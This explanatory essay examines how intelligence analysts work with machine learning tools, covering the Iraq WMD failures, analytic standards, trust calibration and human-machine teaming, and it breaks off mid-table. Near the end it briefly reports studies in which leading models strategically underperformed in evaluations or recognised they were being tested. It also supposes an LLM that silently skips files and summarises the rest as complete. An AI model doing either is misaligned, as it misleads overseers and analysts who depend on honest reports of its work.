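# Human-machine teaming in intelligence analysis and what analysts need in order to trust machine learning systems

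## How intelligence analysis works and where machine learning enters it

Intelligence analysis turns incomplete and often secret information into judgements that a government can act on. All-source analysts carry out the last step, combining information of every kind, from intercepted messages to newspaper articles, into an assessment. An assessment is a written judgement about what is happening or will happen, which states how likely it is and how confident the analyst is in the judgement. Britain's intelligence analysis profession has more than 1,700 members across government, according to the Joint Intelligence Organisation, one of the bodies that write assessments for ministers.

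These analysts increasingly work with machine learning (ML) systems, software that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Some of these systems sort messages or images. Others, called large language models (LLMs), learn from text and can translate, summarise and draft. In human-machine teaming, a person and such a system share a task, and each adjusts to what the other does. Whether the analyst should rely on the system depends on which part of the work it is doing and how serious a mistake there would be.

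### One question through the cycle

Intelligence work is usually described as a cycle with four functions. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Joint Intelligence Organisation and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, describes the British version. Decision-makers set requirements (tasking), the agencies gather material (collection), assessment bodies make sense of it (analysis and assessment), and the finished product goes back to the decision-makers (dissemination). In practice, all four happen at the same time.

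Outsiders can rarely follow a single question through the whole intelligence process. Iraq is an exception because two public inquiries later examined that process in detail. The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) is the group of senior officials that agrees Britain's national assessments. In September 2002, with an American-led invasion in prospect, it set out how Iraq might use chemical and biological weapons if attacked.

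An analyst starts by getting the question right. Under the UK government's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment*, the analyst finds out what decision the customer must make and by when, refines the question, and decides whether it needs an intelligence assessment or only a review of open sources. A poorly framed question can include an untested assumption, as when asking how Iraq would use its weapons of mass destruction assumes that it has some. Sir John Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry reported in 2016 that neither the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) nor policy officials had ever identified and examined the hypothesis that Iraq might have no such weapons or programmes.

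Collectors in the agencies run informants and intercept communications. The all-source analyst decides what information a question needs, finds the gaps in what the government already holds and tasks collectors to fill them. The sources then need checking. Lord Butler's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Committee of Privy Counsellors, 2004; edited text in The Independent's *Intelligence on Iraq's WMD*, 2004) lists questions to settle before anyone considers what a report says. These include whether everyone along the chain quoted the informant accurately, whether he could know what he claims to know, and whether he is inventing things for money or the other side is feeding him information. The chain failed on Iraq, where MI6, the foreign intelligence service, had no direct access to a source on mobile biological laboratories. Butler concluded that if this source's information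 had been reported correctly, the main evidence that Iraq held recently made biological agent would not have existed.

Analysts put the surviving reports into context and test explanations against them. For example, Iraq had been trying to buy aluminium tubes, which might have been meant for rockets or for centrifuges that enrich uranium. The evidence that Butler's committee heard pointed overwhelmingly to rockets, since the tubes would have needed substantial re-engineering to work in a centrifuge. The committee still thought the JIC was right to consider both uses, and found the JIC's wording suitably cautious. Throughout, analysts record their sources and reasoning so that others can retrace the argument.

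During assessment the analyst has to choose, and Butler warned that the choice can favour whatever reinforces earlier conclusions. The JIC's judgements on Iraq relied heavily on the regime's past behaviour. Dissemination did further damage, because the dossier the government published on 24 September 2002 left out the point about re-engineering the tubes, along with warnings about how thin some of the intelligence was. Ministers could read those warnings in the original assessments, but the public could not.

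Hughes and colleagues write that ML can enter this cycle at collection or at analysis, and that in either case the all-source analyst has to put the result in context and explain its limits. This is harder when ML enters at collection. If a collecting agency has used a machine to select and translate a message, the analyst receives the report only after those steps are finished, much as the JIC received reports from an informant whom MI6 had never questioned directly.

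### Puzzles and mysteries

Analysts divide their questions into puzzles and mysteries. A puzzle has a definite answer that somebody could in principle check. *Review of Sensemaking* (2022) reproduces the example of how many nuclear missiles the Soviet Union had. A mystery has no answer yet, because it depends on human choices and future events. *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide for analysts and engineers from the British defence laboratory Dstl, gives the example of a country's foreign policy in ten years' time. For a mystery, the analyst gives a best estimate, perhaps with scenarios that vary the critical factors.

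Whether Iraq held usable stocks of weapons was a puzzle, which people could check after the invasion. What Saddam Hussein would do with such weapons if attacked was a mystery, and the JIC's answer depended on whether Iraq had them, which nobody had established.

The distinction matters for machine learning because puzzles can have known answers. Engineers can collect past cases with known answers, train a system on some and count its errors on the rest. They can't do that for a decision that a foreign leader has yet to make. Still, most mysteries include puzzles, such as translating a speech or counting the vehicles at a base, and analysts can check a machine's work on these even when they can't check the larger judgement. LLMs complicate this a little because they answer both kinds of question in the same fluent prose.

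### The analytic standards

Britain's rules for assessments grew out of the intelligence failure over Iraq. In *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005), its response to the Butler inquiry, the UK government created a Professional Head of Intelligence Analysis (now Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, or PHIA). It also set up a standing team to challenge JIC assessments and enlarged the staff who draft them by about a third. It reported that MI6 had put a senior officer in full-time charge of the quality of its reporting. The Chilcot inquiry later stressed that decision-makers have to understand how strong the evidence is. Hughes and colleagues treat the eight Common Analytical Standards, whose current wording is in PHIA (2025), as formalising the lessons of both inquiries.

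The American counterpart is Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) first issued in 2007 and has since amended. It contains five standards, the fifth of which consists of nine "tradecraft" standards for writing and argument. The two sets overlap heavily, though some rows match less closely than others.

| British standard | What PHIA expects of analysts | Closest part of Directive 203 |
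|---|---|---|
| Independent | Resist pressure to mould analysis to a desired result | Independent of political consideration |
| Clear | Separate information from assumption, explain uncertainty and any change from earlier judgements | Tradecraft standards on uncertainty, assumptions, argument and change |
| Comprehensive | Use all relevant sources, and weigh their gaps, age, reliability and possible deception | Based on all available sources |
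| Auditable | Keep a fully referenced version and a record of methods | Tradecraft standard on sources, data and methodologies |
| Relevant | Answer the question the customer posed | Tradecraft standard on customer relevance |
| Rigorous | Compare rival hypotheses and record the comparison | Tradecraft standard on alternatives |
| Objective | Know one's own assumptions and make judgements that events could contradict | Objective |
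| Timely | Deliver while the product is still useful | Timely |

Two of the American tradecraft standards, one on charts and images and the other on accuracy, have no separate heading in the British standards. Under accuracy, ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements for fear of being wrong, and to word them precisely enough for someone to check later. PHIA comes close to this under "objective", where it asks for a hypothesis, a likelihood and a timeframe in each judgement. The UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment* describes the fixed scale of seven ranges from which British analysts choose the likelihood.

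Neither text mentions machine learning, but both apply to it. An analyst who must record methods and describe the quality of sources has to do so even when a machine supplied the translation or picked the documents. Hughes and colleagues examined where machine learning would make the British standards harder to meet. A triage tool, which sorts material so that analysts read the most relevant part first, may keep showing them familiar material, making it harder to meet the standard that analysis be "comprehensive". But an agency that refuses such tools may also fall short of that standard by leaving relevant material unread. Opaque systems make the audit trail hard to complete. Analysts who think a machine is infallible may stop challenging it, and those who check everything by hand may lose the time it saved.

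A newer US standard for open-source intelligence covers how officers should cite AI-generated reports, classification models and generative AI, according to MeriTalk's *ODNI unveils new open source data AI services guidelines*. On bias in analysis, however, ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* only refers agencies back to Directive 203.

### Classifiers, scores and language models

A classifier puts items into categories. Suppose an agency wants to find messages about smuggled missile parts. People label several thousand old messages as relevant or irrelevant, and a training program adjusts the numbers inside the classifier until its outputs mostly agree with the labels. The classifier then scores each new message from 0 to 1, with higher scores for messages that resemble the relevant examples.

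Someone has to set the threshold score above which messages reach the analyst. With a threshold of 0.8, perhaps 200 of a day's 10,000 messages get through. With a threshold of 0.5, it might be 900, including more of the important messages but also many more irrelevant ones. The threshold therefore determines which messages the analyst never sees, and often someone other than the analyst chose it. A score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90% chance that the message is relevant, and analysts need to interpret the tool's error rates just as carefully.

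An LLM, by contrast, is trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict the next fragment of a word or sentence. Further training steers it towards following instructions and giving answers that people rate as good. It writes a reply one fragment at a time. When it summarises ten intelligence reports, it draws on both the reports and patterns from its training, so it can produce a statement that none of the ten supports. Unlike a classifier's wrong label or missing message, this mistake may appear as a well-made sentence in the middle of a good paragraph, usually with no score attached.

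Both depend on the data they were trained on. If the smugglers change their vocabulary, a classifier trained on last year's messages will start to miss them, and the analyst may see no sign of this on screen. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vela and colleagues in which models degraded over time in 91 per cent of cases, as new data diverged from the training data. They also describe a system trained on past military assessments that tends to repeat those assessments instead of reflecting present circumstances. The JIC did something similar in 2002 without machine learning. When systems are chained, so that one translates, another selects and a third summarises, their errors can compound.

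### From sorting to drafting

In 2020 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, reviewed how British agencies could use AI. Hughes and colleagues list the three priorities it named for intelligence analysis. The first was language and audiovisual processing (machine translation, speaker identification, object recognition and video summarisation). The second was filtering and triage of material from bulk collection, which means gathering communications data in quantity and searching it afterwards. The third was behavioural analytics, which looks for patterns in data about individual people. AI was attractive for this work because of the volume of material. Dstl remarks that reading everything now available would take millions of analysts. Hughes and colleagues also cite a 2019 estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that AI support could save each all-source analyst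 more than 45 working days a year, though this was a projection and not a measurement of analysts at work.

All three RUSI uses come before the assessment. By 2026 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had gone further and used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said this publicly on 9 April 2026, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), and added that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* describes these as projects the agency tested, in areas such as data processing and translation, so the figure is not a count of tools in daily use.

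The report attracted most of the attention, and Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes it as written without human involvement. None of the three accounts identifies the report's subject or readers, or says whether an analyst checked it before it went out. A daily digest of foreign broadcasts and a judgement on a rival's war plans would both count as intelligence reports, but they would call for very different degrees of trust. The announcement is therefore strong evidence of where the agency is heading but weak evidence that a machine can carry out an all-source assessment by itself.

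Under Ellis's plans, as reported by Semafor, the CIA will build AI "co-workers" into all of its analytic platforms within two years. They will sort material, flag trends, help to draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. Within a decade, he expects officers to manage teams of AI agents. He also said that the co-workers would not do the analysts' thinking, but that may prove difficult to ensure, because drafting key judgements involves choosing which conclusion comes first and how firmly to state it. These judgements are the part of an assessment that a busy minister or president reads. An analyst who starts from a machine's draft is still responsible for those choices, but the draft already contains a version of them.

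Other agencies have disclosed less. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) describes a presidential memorandum of June 2026 that ordered American agencies to buy AI faster, and a reorganisation of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence service, that included a new mission centre for AI. The NSA was due to begin the change in October 2026 and finish in January 2027. These details come from press reports that relied on unnamed sources, and they concern organisational structure more than analysts' daily work. In Britain, the heads of GCHQ and the JIC wrote in their 2024 foreword to Hughes and colleagues' study that AI was not new to either GCHQ or the assessment community, and warned of being overwhelmed by data without it. They gave no count of AI projects. Semafor reported that MI6 was also using AI by 2024.

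### Why trust is harder here than elsewhere

Many professions use classifiers and LLMs, but in intelligence the people under study are often trying to mislead the analyst. Butler noted that the information sought through intelligence is, by definition, deliberately concealed. An adversary who guesses what a classifier looks for can avoid it or plant material for it to find. Hughes and colleagues left attacks on the systems for later research. Analysts can also be too suspicious. The Iraq Inquiry found that officials dismissed Iraq's statements that it had no weapons as further evidence of a strategy of denial, and attributed the absence of evidence to concealment. Under that interpretation, almost nothing Iraq did could count against the theory that it had weapons. A system trained on reports based on this reasoning would learn to interpret evidence the same way.

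Secrecy can keep intelligence from the people who could catch mistakes in it. In September 2002 MI6 issued a report that fed into the dossier, but the experts in the Defence Intelligence Staff who could have judged it never saw it. Butler blamed unduly strict compartments. Similar restrictions can affect an ML system. Its builders may lack clearance for the material it will process, and its users may be unable to find out what data it was trained on.

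The events that matter most are also rare. Wars, coups and surprise attacks leave few examples to train on, and those examples differ from one another. A system that predicted "no attack tomorrow" every day would almost always be right but would be useless for warning. PHIA wants analysts to examine rival hypotheses with particular care when an unlikely event would have grave consequences, which is where past data help least.

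Finally, analysts may not learn whether they were right until much later, if ever. If a warning leads a government to move troops and no attack follows, the warning may have been wrong or it may have prevented the attack. Dstl's researchers found that they rarely knew what would have happened had people acted differently, and that few military staff were free to take part in controlled tests. Even a puzzle can go unsolved for years. In July 2004, more than a year after the invasion of Iraq, Butler's committee concluded that the country had not had significant stocks, if any, of chemical or biological weapons fit for use, but that it would be rash to say none would ever be found, since some might be hidden in the sand.

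## What it means to trust a machine learning system

An analyst has to decide whether to act on a tool's output before she knows whether it is right, so trust matters. It would not matter if she could check every output instantly or had nothing to lose from a mistake.

In ordinary speech, "trust" covers what the analyst thinks of the tool, what she does with its output, and how good the tool is. These often don't match, so an agency that measures one when it cares about another will misjudge how well the tool is working.

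### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation that involves uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a person or a machine. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output, whatever one's attitude to it. Lee and See connect the two through a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action if circumstances allow. An analyst can therefore trust a tool without relying on it. For example, she may believe that a triage tool has worked well, expect it to help her again, and intend to use it, but not open it because setting up the search would take longer than reading the messages.

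Trustworthiness is a tool's actual fitness for a given task in given conditions. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, tie it to a "contract", the particular thing the user trusts the system to do. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep that contract, so calling a model trustworthy means little unless the contract is named. A translation model, for example, might be good enough to give the gist of a Russian news report but unable to convey how serious a threat would sound to a native speaker.

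*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which is about people at work, defines trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", in the expectation that the other will do something important, whether or not anyone can monitor it. This definition treats trust as an intention, whereas Lee and See treat it as an attitude, so two studies of "trust" may be measuring different things.

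Mayer and colleagues trace trust to three qualities that people see in each other. Ability is competence in a particular domain, benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, and integrity is keeping to principles that person accepts. Someone can lack any one of these and still have the others. For example, a kind mentor who doesn't understand the organisation can damage a junior colleague's career, and a mentor who understands it but has no attachment to the colleague may tell others about a mistake the colleague confided.

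Lee and See adapt these qualities to machines as performance, process and purpose. For a triage tool, performance is how many relevant messages it has found so far. Process is whether its way of ranking messages suits the material. Purpose is whether the analyst is using it for the job its designers intended.

When trust and trustworthiness don't match, two kinds of failure tend to follow, which Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called misuse and disuse. Misuse is over-reliance. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Disuse is neglect of a tool that would have helped. False alarms commonly cause it, often because designers set the alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the event is. Parasuraman and Riley also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate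 a task without due regard for how this affects the people who must work with the result.

Jacovi and colleagues add that trust is warranted only if the tool's trustworthiness causes it. They propose testing this by measuring the user's trust, secretly making the model better or worse, and measuring trust again. If an analyst trusts a tool because its screens look professional, her trust would stay the same when the model got worse, which would show that it was never warranted.

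### The argument for calibrated trust

The argument against maximising trust in a machine learning system has four premises. The temptation to maximise trust is especially strong for an agency that has just paid for a system.

1. An agency adopts a tool to get better assessments, or equally good ones sooner. Trust is only a means to this.
2. Every tool does better on some tasks, and in some conditions, than on others.
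3. Rejecting a tool's output makes the work worse where the tool does better than the analyst would alone. Accepting the output makes the work worse where the tool does worse than she would.
4. Analysts tend to rely more on tools that they trust more.

Analysts who trust a tool more in general therefore accept more of its output, both good and bad. The agency needs calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the tool's trustworthiness in the task at hand.

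Variation in a model's accuracy between tasks matters for trust. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that is right only half the time, no better than chance, but whose errors follow a pattern. Suppose it identifies ships well and aircraft badly. An analyst who knew only its overall score would reject it, but one who also knew the pattern could use it for ships. In Jacovi and colleagues' view, trusting a model to be correct means trusting that one can tell when it is correct.

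Lee and See have terms for how finely trust follows capability. With good resolution, a large difference in capability produces a large difference in trust. With functional specificity, the analyst trusts a product's translation function more than its summaries if the translations are better. With temporal specificity, her trust changes when the tool or the situation does. (The calibration of a model, which concerns the probabilities it attaches to its answers, is a separate subject.)

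Missing one message about an imminent attack may be far worse than reading fifty irrelevant ones. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue for weighing each error by how much harm it does, partly because the choice between relying on the person and relying on the machine hardly matters when both are about equally likely to be right.

The link from trust to reliance is the weakest part of the argument. Lee and See hold that trust guides reliance without fully determining it, and recent data are consistent with this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' stated reliance on an AI system with how often they followed its advice. The correlation was 0.425, so stated reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Workload, deadlines, self-confidence and orders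 from superiors can also affect whether people follow a system's advice. Calibrating analysts' trust makes appropriate reliance more likely, but an agency still has to check how its analysts use the system.

For a particular tool and group of users, the main problem may be too little trust, in which case more trust is the right aim. *Trusting machine intelligence* (Mayer, 2023), a Norwegian defence study, cites Australian research that found deep scepticism of autonomous weapons among service members. But it also reports that people often expect a new machine to work perfectly and then, after its first errors, trust it less than they should. So the same analysts could need to trust a tool less in the first month and more in the third.

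### Two analysts who accept ninety answers

Suppose a tool answers 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a message concerns missile parts, and gets 80 right. Analyst X accepts 76 of the right answers and 14 of the wrong ones. Analyst Y accepts all 80 right answers and 10 wrong ones. Both accepted 90 answers, so in a log of acceptances they would appear to rely on the tool equally.

Two rates show the difference. The over-reliance rate is the share of the tool's wrong answers that the analyst accepts, and the under-reliance rate is the share of its right answers that she rejects. The table adds two imaginary colleagues for comparison, one who accepts every answer and one who accepts 90 answers picked at random.

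| | Accepts everything | Accepts 90 at random | Analyst X | Analyst Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 80 | 80 | 72 | 76 | 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | 20 | 18 | 14 | 10 |
| Over-reliance rate | 100% | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| Under-reliance rate | 0% | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| Cases the analyst gets right | 80 | 74 | 82 | 90 |

Each question has only two possible answers, so an analyst who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one. X therefore gets 82 cases right, only two more than if she had accepted every answer. Y gets 90, which is the most anyone who accepts 90 of the tool's answers can get. Only 80 of the tool's answers are right, so at least 10 of those accepted must be wrong.

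Guo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of loss. One comes from relying on the machine too often or too seldom. The other, which they call discrimination loss, comes from failing to tell when the machine is more likely than the person to be right. X's shortfall of eight cases against Y is all discrimination loss. The random accepter seems to rely on the tool too little, because she gets 74 cases right and would do better to accept everything. Yet she also seems to rely on it too much, because 18 of her 26 mistakes are wrong answers that she accepted. Guo and colleagues point to published experiments whose results contain this contradiction. Her problem is poor judgement about which answers to accept, and telling her to trust the tool more or less would not improve that judgement.

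*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of how people use AI advice and reaches a similar view of the measurements. Neither the rate of agreement with a tool nor ratings of trust show whether the agreement was appropriate. The review also describes a weakness in the two rates. If Y accepts a wrong answer, she may have abandoned a correct view, or she may have been about to make the same mistake herself. To tell these apart, most of the studies had participants answer alone before seeing the advice. Researchers can then count how often people who were wrong switched to the tool's right answer, and how often people who were right kept their answer when the tool was wrong.

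X and Y are invented, but their over-reliance rates are realistic. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode incorrect advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, so they accepted about 60% of the system's errors. It is hard to tell from this literature whether trained analysts would do better, because in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, and many of the tasks were unrelated to their expertise.

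### Four hard cases

Suppose an agency orders an analyst to use a translation tool that she distrusts. She uses it every day, so usage is high even though her trust is low. Mayer and colleagues describe a similar situation between people, who may cooperate without trust because a manager would punish deceit or because they have no alternative. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes earlier research in which people accepted AI advice despite reservations about the system. Neither the analyst's reliance nor her distrust determines whether she is right to use the tool. If it translates better than she could in the time she has, her reliance is appropriate and her distrust is misplaced. If it doesn't, the order comes close to what Parasuraman and Riley call abuse.

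Luck makes it harder to tell whether trust is warranted. A tool that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions will get five out of five right about once in 32 attempts, so an agency that tries out 32 worthless tools on five questions each should expect one perfect score. Trust in that tool is unwarranted, because the tool has no capability that could have caused the trust. For Jacovi and colleagues, trust that comes from a record of results is trust in the evaluation behind the record, and five questions are a poor evaluation. An analyst's trust is also unwarranted if she trusts a good tool for its attractive interface, even if the tool never lets her down. Her trust may match the tool's trustworthiness, but only by coincidence, and the match would not last if the tool changed.

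Such a change can happen overnight, when a vendor replaces the model but leaves the interface the same. Suppose the new model is right in 85 cases out of 100 instead of 80, but makes its mistakes in different places. Analyst Y did so well because she had learned where the old model went wrong. If she keeps rejecting ten answers in every hundred by the old signs, and these no longer have any connection with the errors, she will on average get 78 cases right, down from 90, even though the model has improved. Her trust rested on good evidence about the old model. Only temporal specificity would protect her, and that requires somebody to tell her about the change.

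A human source's ability to report can change even when his character does not. Suppose an official who has reported accurately on his country's missile programme moves to the agriculture ministry. He remains as honest and as well disposed towards the service that runs him, but he can no longer report on missiles, apart from what he remembers or hears from former colleagues. Mayer and colleagues stress that ability is specific to a domain, so the analyst should trust him less on missiles and perhaps more on harvests. A model can likewise become less able when the material it analyses changes, as when the smugglers change their vocabulary.

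### Grading a source and grading a model

Intelligence services already have a method for deciding how far to trust a human source. Under NATO's Admiralty code, they rate the source's reliability from A to E, mainly on past record, and the credibility of the particular report from 1 to 5, mainly on how well it fits other information. An F means they cannot yet judge the source, and a 6 means they cannot judge the report. The two ratings are independent, so an improbable report from a usually reliable source is rated B5, while a report from an unreliable source that other sources confirm is rated E1.

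It would be natural to grade a model the way analysts grade human sources, with test results in place of the letter for the source's reliability and a check on the individual output in place of the number for the information's credibility. Keeping the two grades separate is a good habit, because a model with a strong record can still get a particular answer wrong. Models are also easier to test than human sources, because an agency can give a model a thousand questions with known answers, change one thing and ask them again.

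The comparison between a model and a human source fails in several places, though. A single letter grade works tolerably for a person whose competence is roughly known, but a model's performance can differ sharply between two languages or two kinds of image, and one grade would hide this. Mayer and colleagues cite early research in which a speaker's credibility depended on his expertise and on whether he had a reason to lie. Much of the work of judging an informant is deciding whether he has such a reason, whereas an ordinary classifier has no interests of its own. But people connected with it may have interests, including a vendor who wants a contract renewed and an adversary who plants material for the classifier to find.

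When two informants who don't know each other tell the same story, it is more likely to be true. Two analysts who get the same answer from one model, or from two products built on it, don't have that added support, because they have in effect asked one source twice. A faulty model can also affect more reports than an unreliable informant, who spoils only his own. A translation model, for example, can introduce errors into the reports of every source whose words pass through it.

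Often the model only processes information from another source. When it translates an informant's message, the informant is the source and the model is closer to an interpreter, so the analyst needs to judge both. A good translation can't improve a poor source, and a report graded B2 deserves less trust than its grade implies if nobody knows how well the model handles the dialect.

### Whether "trust" is the right word

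One objection is that "trust" is the wrong word, because people can rely on machines, as they rely on ladders, but cannot trust them. Trust between people includes an expectation of goodwill, which is why a friend's broken promise feels like betrayal and a broken ladder doesn't. A machine has no goodwill, and on this view, talking about trusting it encourages analysts to treat it as a colleague and to feel less responsible for its errors.

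Some standard accounts support this. Mayer and colleagues limit their definition of trust to a party that seems to act with volition. Lee and See concede that automation has no intentions and that loyalty and benevolence are the most fundamental elements of trust between people. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that users' trust in a machine can count simply as reliance when they attribute no intentions to it.

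Trust has more than one component. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, draws on research by Malle and Ullman, who found that everyday words for trust fall into two groups. Performance trust concerns whether someone is reliable and capable, and moral trust concerns whether they are sincere and ethical. An analyst who trusts a classifier has performance trust in it, which does not require the machine to have goodwill. The word "reliance" cannot replace "trust" here, because it refers to behaviour rather than attitude, and an analyst may rely on a tool she distrusts.

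Wood goes further and argues that moral qualities can matter in machines as well. A targeting system may find and hit vehicles reliably while taking no account of nearby civilians, and a system that strikes less often because its designers built in restraint might deserve more trust. The example is good, but the restraint came from the designers. Lee and See similarly write that automation embodies its designers' intentions. The objection is therefore right that moral trust belongs with people, but wrong to conclude that machines cannot be trusted in any other sense. Its warning about language also has some force, because LLMs write like humans by default, and Michael Mayer notes that human-like speech can encourage people to trust a machine too much.

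### Who or what the analyst is trusting

An analyst who says she trusts a tool may mean the tool itself, the company that built it, the agency that approved it or the colleague who recommended it. Lee and See distinguish trust in institutions, in a network of acquaintances and in a particular partner, and report no reliable relationship between general and specific trust. High trust in an agency does not show that its staff trust a particular tool or that they should trust it.

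Each kind of trust needs its own evidence. To trust the tool, analysts need to know how it performs on material like their own. To trust the builder, they need to know whether the company discloses faults and announces changes, as Y needed it to when her model changed overnight. To trust the agency, they need to know whether the tests were hard enough and whether anyone acts on complaints. In *Trusted Partners*, Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) found that American defence research concentrated on engineering features that would "build trust into the system", which they judged necessary but not sufficient. According to an earlier naval study they quote, trust is not an innate trait of a system, because it also depends on how the operator experiences the system's behaviour.

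Most analysts will have to base some of their trust in a model on other people's judgment, because they lack the time or the clearance to test it themselves. Jacovi and colleagues accept that an expert's opinion can give other people warranted trust, even if the expert has nothing at stake. Michael Mayer describes a proposal by Roff and Danks for military units, in which one member works closely with an autonomous system as a kind of liaison officer, and the others trust the system through that person. An analytic team could do the same. The arrangement depends on how well the liaison knows the system, and if she moves to another post, the team may keep trusting the system without the knowledge that justified its trust.

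The minister who reads the assessment has probably never seen the machine learning tool. She trusts the analyst and the organisation that issued the assessment to have made the necessary checks. If the analyst copied the tool's summary without reading the reports it summarises, the minister is relying on the tool without knowing it.

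## Whether a machine can be a member of a team

Intelligence agencies and armed forces often speak of human-machine "teams", a word that implies more than a shared task. Ten translators who each take a tenth of a captured archive share a task, yet any of them could leave without changing how the others work. *What, Why and When?* (Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto, 2024), a study of military human-machine teams, uses a definition from research on human teams, in which members depend on one another, adapt to one another and work towards a goal they all value, each in a particular role. The definition also specifies that members are people, so a machine can qualify only if membership depends on behaviour rather than on being human.

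Suppose a minister asks whether a foreign government will invade a disputed island within three months. One analyst has a week to write the assessment. She has 400 reports and an LLM that can search, translate, summarise and draft.

### What teamwork requires

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) lists four requirements for people who work together. They must agree to do so, usually tacitly, in what the paper calls the Basic Compact. They must be able to predict one another's actions and to direct one another. They must also maintain common ground, meaning the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share. The ten challenges concern what a machine would have to do to meet these requirements.

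McDermott, Walker and colleagues (2017) tried to make such research usable by people who buy and build military systems in *Quenching the Thirst for Human-Machine Teaming Guidance*. The team, based mainly at MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, reviewed 76 papers, summarised 39 and grouped the advice under ten themes. Several themes, such as common ground, predictability and directability, directly match Klein's requirements.

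Team members have to work constantly to maintain common ground. Klein and colleagues watched an army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a shared display. The brigade commander couldn't tell whether one of his staff had seen it, so he called to check. The analyst has a similar problem if a colleague tells her on Wednesday that a collecting agency has withdrawn its report on landing craft. The LLM's draft will still rely on that report unless someone tells the system, and even then she may not know which sentences depended on it. MITRE's theme of observability applies here because she needs to see which information went into each conclusion. A list of sources and assumptions, linked to the paragraphs that use them, would let her find the affected sentences.

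Klein and colleagues warn that making a machine more adaptable may also make it less predictable. An LLM adapts to small changes in wording, so the analyst may get one summary when she asks about plans to "invade" the island and a different one when she asks about plans to "land troops". People become predictable to each other by working together for a long time, and bureaucracies with high staff turnover use procedures to make up for the lack of shared experience. An agency could make an LLM more predictable in the same way, by keeping one version of the model and giving analysts standard prompts for recurring jobs.

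An analyst can direct an LLM in plain English, but it may not fully follow her instructions. If she tells it to disregard one informant, it may drop his name from the summary but keep a conclusion based on his reports. Klein and colleagues recommend explicit policies that limit what a machine may do and that people can change without rewriting its code. In this case, removing the informant's reports from the files the model can open is more reliable than telling it to ignore them.

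Machines can also hide a problem by compensating for it. When ice on the wings makes an aircraft's lift uneven, the autopilot may compensate so smoothly that the crew learn of the problem only when the autopilot is near its limit, and they then have to take over an aircraft that is already hard to control. An LLM can similarly hide conflicts in evidence. If two reports disagree about whether the invasion force has received ammunition, a summary that "preparations are continuing" hides the disagreement because it is consistent with both. Under MITRE's theme of directing attention, the system should point out the conflict. Flagging every discrepancy in 400 reports would be little more useful than flagging none, though, and Klein and colleagues observe that alarms with fixed thresholds tend to go off too early or too late.

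The Basic Compact is the hardest requirement for a machine to meet. Under this agreement, anyone who stops contributing has to tell the others, so an LLM that failed to open 30 of the 400 files should report this instead of summarising the other 370 as if they were the full set. In 2004, Klein and colleagues thought no existing or foreseeable automation could fully enter into such an agreement. They thought machines might one day join teams the way a young child or a novice can, taking language literally and missing nuance.

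Much of that description no longer fits LLMs, which handle loosely worded requests well. It is less certain that they will reliably signal a lack of effort. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, cites experiments in controlled settings in which leading models strategically underperformed in evaluations or recognised that they were being tested. The paper says that most current AI agents probably have no hidden agenda. Still, a human colleague who held back effort without telling anyone would have broken the compact.

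Signalling, monitoring and correcting misunderstandings all take time, so Klein and colleagues include limiting the effort spent on coordination among their ten challenges. If the analyst spends two days keeping the LLM up to date to save one day of reading, she would do better to use it for translation and write the assessment herself.

MITRE's remaining themes go beyond these requirements. "Exploring the solution space", for example, means that person and machine can generate several distinct options and compare them quickly. In the island example, these would be rival explanations of why ships are gathering. MITRE's design requirements include letting users add information the algorithm did not consider. The analyst might know that the foreign navy holds an exercise every spring, which would make the gathering less alarming.

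### Four ways to divide the work

The analyst could use the same LLM as a tool, an assistant, a delegate or a teammate. The table shows how the work would change.

| Arrangement | What the LLM does | Who frames the question | Who checks | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Translates the messages the analyst selects | The analyst, with the minister's office | The analyst or a linguist, against the originals | The analyst and her agency |
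| Assistant | Suggests explanations, drafts paragraphs and criticises hers | The analyst, influenced by its suggestions | The analyst, for each suggestion she uses | The analyst and her agency |
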